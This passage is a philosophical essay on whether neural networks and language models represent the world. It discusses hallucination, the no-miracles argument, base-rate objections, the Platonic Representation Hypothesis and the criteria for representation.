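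We understand what language models write. Sometimes a model hallucinates, or makes something up, such as a book that nobody wrote. According to Denson, we can identify this as a mistake only because we take most of the model's other words to be about the same books and authors we talk about. He traces this connection to the training text, which was written by people who had bodies and lived among the things they described. Their individual beliefs don't pass intact into the model, but together they shape what it writes, so its words refer indirectly to our world.

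Fazi answers that it is the human reader who finds a hallucination plausible and who discovers that it is false. The model produces a probable continuation whether or not the result is true. She says that people and models exchange text, but not necessarily its meaning. She compares this to a visit from extraterrestrials, who would still approach us from their own world, and concludes that there are three worlds: the machines', ours and a shared one. She denies that this makes her a relativist, because she thinks comparing the machines' representations with ours is difficult but possible.

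Denson's argument is transcendental too, and Fazi's answer works as a substitution objection. To recognise a sentence as false, we only have to interpret it as about our world. If letter tiles shaken from a box happened to spell "Paris is in Spain", we could see that the sentence was false, although the box wasn't referring to Paris. Denson says we have no alternative to assuming a common world, and he thinks this entitles us to consider the assumption largely correct. But needing an assumption to interpret a text doesn't make the assumption true.

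His conclusion has better support. A box of tiles hardly ever produces a true sentence about Paris, whereas a good language model does so reliably. The model has had no direct contact with Paris, but information can pass through intermediaries. If I read a thermometer to a friend over the phone, she learns the temperature without seeing the thermometer. Similarly, text by people who know Paris carries information about Paris. If a model's internal states carry that information and the model uses it to answer questions, those states represent something about Paris by our definition.

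Fazi may still be right that the model organises this information in a way that is alien to us. But she goes too far in saying that, from the model's perspective, its outputs are true insofar as they cohere with its encodings. A bat tracks a moth by echo and a person tracks the same moth by sight, but both can be wrong about where it is.

### Would success be a miracle?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect networks to this world with a different argument, borrowed from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam argued that we would have to regard the success of science as miraculous without scientific realism, the view that our best theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things they mention, such as electrons, exist. If nothing like electrons existed, it would be a remarkable coincidence that theories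 about them predicted so much so well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat a trained network as a theory, because both turn a large amount of data into predictions about new cases. They argue that networks' extraordinary success at this would be miraculous if their representations and computations didn't roughly correspond to entities and laws in the training data, and so in the natural world. They conclude that the internal representations probably correspond to real things, and that the theory implicit in the network is a useful guide to how the task works.

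Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, since they don't claim that success without correspondence is impossible. Their definition of a representation is stricter than ours in one respect. Following work by Jacqueline Harding, they require that a state carry information, that the network use it, and that the state be able to misrepresent. For example, a researcher should be able to insert a representation of a cat while the network processes a picture of a dog, and predictably make the network more likely to treat the dog as a cat. We can't tell from good predictions alone whether this would work.

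The step from the training data to the natural world is doubtful for language models. A model that predicts fantasy novels well has to track which characters are dragons, and probably encode that dragons breathe fire, but no dragons exist for its states to correspond to. Predicting text well is evidence that a model has captured regularities in what people write. Success is better evidence that the model has captured regularities in the world itself if the text is mostly true, or if the task depends on the facts, as when a program has to run or an experiment can check a predicted protein structure.

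Critics of Putnam's argument have three standard replies, and they don't all apply equally well to networks.

One problem is that inferring from a network's success that its representations match the world neglects base rates. Suppose 90% of networks with matching representations succeed, and only 5% of the others do. If only one network in a hundred has matching representations, then out of 10,000 networks, 90 of the 100 that match will succeed, along with 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 15% of the successful networks will have matching representations.

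Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a Bayesian version by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids this mistake. It mainly takes account of how often theories in a field succeed. If 20% of all networks succeed, then with the same two rates about 18% of networks must have matching representations, and a successful network has a 79% chance of having them.

This helps only if we know how often networks succeed without matching representations. If the rate is 15% instead of 5%, the 79% falls to 30%. If it is 20%, the overall success rate is what we'd expect if no network had matching representations. Philosophers of science can hardly measure this rate, because they can't produce thousands of rival theories on demand. Researchers can train thousands of networks and look inside them. When they did this for grid cells, most of the successful networks lacked the structure. The base-rate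 objection applies to networks, but researchers can often answer it for one structure at a time. To do so, they also have to count the failures, which companies rarely publish.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a Darwinian reply to Putnam. Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the surviving ones succeed. This seems to fit networks even better, since training adjusts a network until it does well and developers then release the best version. But selection doesn't explain why a network keeps succeeding on inputs that played no part in choosing it. Suppose 1,024 programs each predict a different sequence of heads and tails for ten coin tosses. One will get every toss right. Selection fully explains its record, and we'd expect it to get about half of the next ten right. A language model selected on last year's text still predicts this year's text far better than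 chance, so it must have captured some regularity that persists. Van Fraassen's reply therefore seems weak against success on new inputs, although the regularity could be much narrower than a model of the world.

The most serious objection is that false theories can be very successful. The philosopher Larry Laudan listed many of them, including theories of heat as a fluid and of light as a wave in an invisible substance called the aether. Ptolemy's model put the Earth at the centre, yet predicted the planets' positions well for its time. There are similar cases among networks, such as the orbit model that predicted the planets' motion accurately but showed no sign of having learned gravity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that a model may have memorised answers or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics".

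Realists often respond that only the parts of a theory that produced its success have to be true. Augustin-Jean Fresnel, for example, believed in the aether, and his equations for the reflection of light survived when physicists gave up the aether. We could similarly argue that whatever produces a network's success must match the world in the relevant respects. But researchers have to intervene on the network to find out what produces its success, so the argument can't replace their work.

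*Explaining AI's successes* (2026), a paper in the journal *Synthese*, reaches an even weaker conclusion. It revises an earlier no-miracles argument for AI by the same philosophers and claims only that successful systems contain quasi-representations, states that would be representations if they were about something. The example is GraphCast, an AI weather forecasting system. A pattern in such a system might rise and fall with the air pressure over Iceland and improve the forecast, whether or not it is about air pressure. The philosophers say the new argument is more plausible because its conclusion is weaker, and that even people who reject realism could accept it. By our definition, which requires only information and use, some quasi-representations may already count as representations.

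Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply the no-miracles argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations in every layer, and interventions on the activations have the expected effects, it would be a striking coincidence if the explanation had nothing to do with how the network works. This version is more convincing than the original argument because the predictions are so detailed. But they add that each network has a unique ideal explanation, which the argument doesn't support, because two explanations could make the same correct predictions, as with the tiny network that implements two different algorithms for matching pairs.

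### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Even if one task allows many possible representations, a long list of difficult tasks may allow only a few. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024), which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can do it. They take this as advice for modelling the brain, reasoning that a network that does something difficult is more likely to resemble the brain than one that solves a toy problem, because there are fewer other ways to succeed.

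Part of the principle is simple logic. Anything that can do both of two tasks can do the first, so adding a task never adds solutions. But it doesn't follow that the remaining solutions are more alike. Suppose we place five mechanisms on a line according to how they work, at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20. The average distance between two of them is 8. Eliminating mechanisms can't increase the greatest distance between any two, but if an added task eliminates the ones at 2, 3 and 4, the average distance rises to 19.

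Some differences between networks remain no matter how many tasks the networks have to perform, such as a rotation of the activations that the next layer undoes. Harder tasks may also need larger networks, which can contain mechanisms that a smaller one couldn't. So the principle is best understood as a claim about a tendency, and we have to decide which differences to ignore before we can test it.

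In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Besides the shrinking set of solutions, they give two reasons to expect this. Larger networks are more likely to find a good shared solution if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, a photograph of a boat and the sentence "a boat on a lake" are two shadows of the same scene.

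They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. They consider a kind of training that makes the similarity between two observations depend on how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose boats appear in 10% of scenes and water in 20%. If the two were unrelated, they'd appear together in 2% of scenes. If they appear together in 8%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 4. This ratio comes from the scenes, so a model that learned it from pictures and one that learned it from descriptions would agree, provided that pictures and descriptions both preserve all the information about the scenes. Real descriptions don't preserve it all, since "a boat on a lake" fits millions of photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and that some things are easy to show in a picture and hard to put into words,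 or the reverse.

### How similar are the networks?

Huh and colleagues mostly measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 pictures with captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in the model's activations. The score is the average share of neighbours that a picture and its caption have in common. A pair that shares two of its ten neighbours scores 0.2. Rotating a model's activations doesn't affect the score, because the neighbours stay the same.

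Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though they had learned only from text. The hypothesis predicts this trend, but the highest similarity score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect match is noise or a sign of important differences.

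Two models could score 0.16 by agreeing only about broad categories. Suppose the 1,024 items fall into 16 equal categories, such as ships, birds and buildings. If the models agree perfectly about the categories but about nothing within them, each model's 10 nearest neighbours for an item are a random selection from the 63 others in its category. On average, the models will share 10/63 of their neighbours, which gives a score of 0.16. Two models with a common model of reality might also get this score. With a thousand times as many items in the same 16 categories, the score for models that agree only about categories would fall almost to zero, so a large set of items is a much better test of whether models agree about details.

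The choice of measure also matters. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić report that making networks wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores computed after shuffling the items, which removes any real correspondence. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared. Image and text models still represented the same items as neighbours, though not at matching distances. This supports what Gröger and colleagues call the Aristotelian hypothesis, which is weaker than the original.

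Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more favourable evidence in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They learned to translate one text model's vectors into another's without using any text that both models had encoded. This would hardly be possible unless the two models arranged texts in similar ways, since the method has no other information to use. Successful translation is better evidence of detailed agreement than finding that the models share a few nearest neighbours.

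Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show what they represent. Most text models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, so they could converge on the habits of writers, including their mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the no-miracles argument could explain the convergence, because networks that predict better would come closer to the true structure of the process that produced the data. For a text model, that process includes the people who wrote the text, some of whom are novelists or astrologers. Convergence between text models and vision models is more informative, since what a camera records doesn't depend on a writer's beliefs. But people still choose what to photograph, and they often caption the photos.

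### This world, and the human view of it

Researchers can also ask directly whether language models meet the conditions that philosophers set for representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*, 2026), Goldstein and Levinstein do this using five conditions from the leading theories. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in reasoning of a familiar kind, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. Their ability to carry information should also come from a process of selection.

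They argue that language models meet all five. Their argument differs from the ones above because they don't claim that success requires representations, and they take much of their evidence from inside networks. For information, their main example is Othello-GPT. For structure, they cite studies of how language models represent colours and directions.

Each condition can be spelled out in more than one way. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the right background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state make it more probable. An accurate but imperfect probe supports the weaker claim better than the stronger one. A single state also has to meet all five conditions. Showing that a state in Othello-GPT carries information and that a colour representation in another model has the right structure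 doesn't establish that any one state meets them all. The case is strongest where researchers have both read and changed the same activations in the same model.

Van Fraassen used selection to explain success without truth, but the last condition uses it to explain representation. On some theories, a state represents something partly because a process selected it for carrying information about that thing. Goldstein and Levinstein count training as such a process. They also note that the first stage of training rewards a language model for predicting text and does not directly reward it for representing the world or the truth. So a sceptic might say that training selects states only for tracking words.

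Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a similar inference, that because a model's training rewards predicting the next word, predicting the next word is all it does. We can't infer from the training objective how a network achieves it. A model might predict the next word in a sentence about a journey by keeping track of which city the traveller has reached, or it might use some cue in the wording. To find out which, we have to test the model.

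Researchers have made a more modest inference from success to representation in the case of grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular. Language models usually get such sentences right, which suggests that they keep track of whether the subject is plural. In one study, models trained only on text in which the subject and verb were next to each other still handled sentences in which many words separated them. In another, researchers erased information about number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at choosing the verb. The researchers could therefore say what the success was, which shortcut it excluded and which information the model used. We don't have evidence this complete for the claim that a language model represents a world.

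Even if a network represents this world, its general success is little evidence that it does so as people do. Huh and colleagues found that the similarities between colours in language models' representations resemble those in human colour perception, but this evidence covers only colours, and the models learned from what people wrote about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that networks and people currently use different concepts. They distinguish the hope that networks will come to learn the same concepts as people from the hope that people could learn the networks' concepts if someone explained them well. A network might, for instance, sort proteins by a property that no biologist had noticed. It would then represent something real in a way that no person did, at least until a researcher worked out what the property was.
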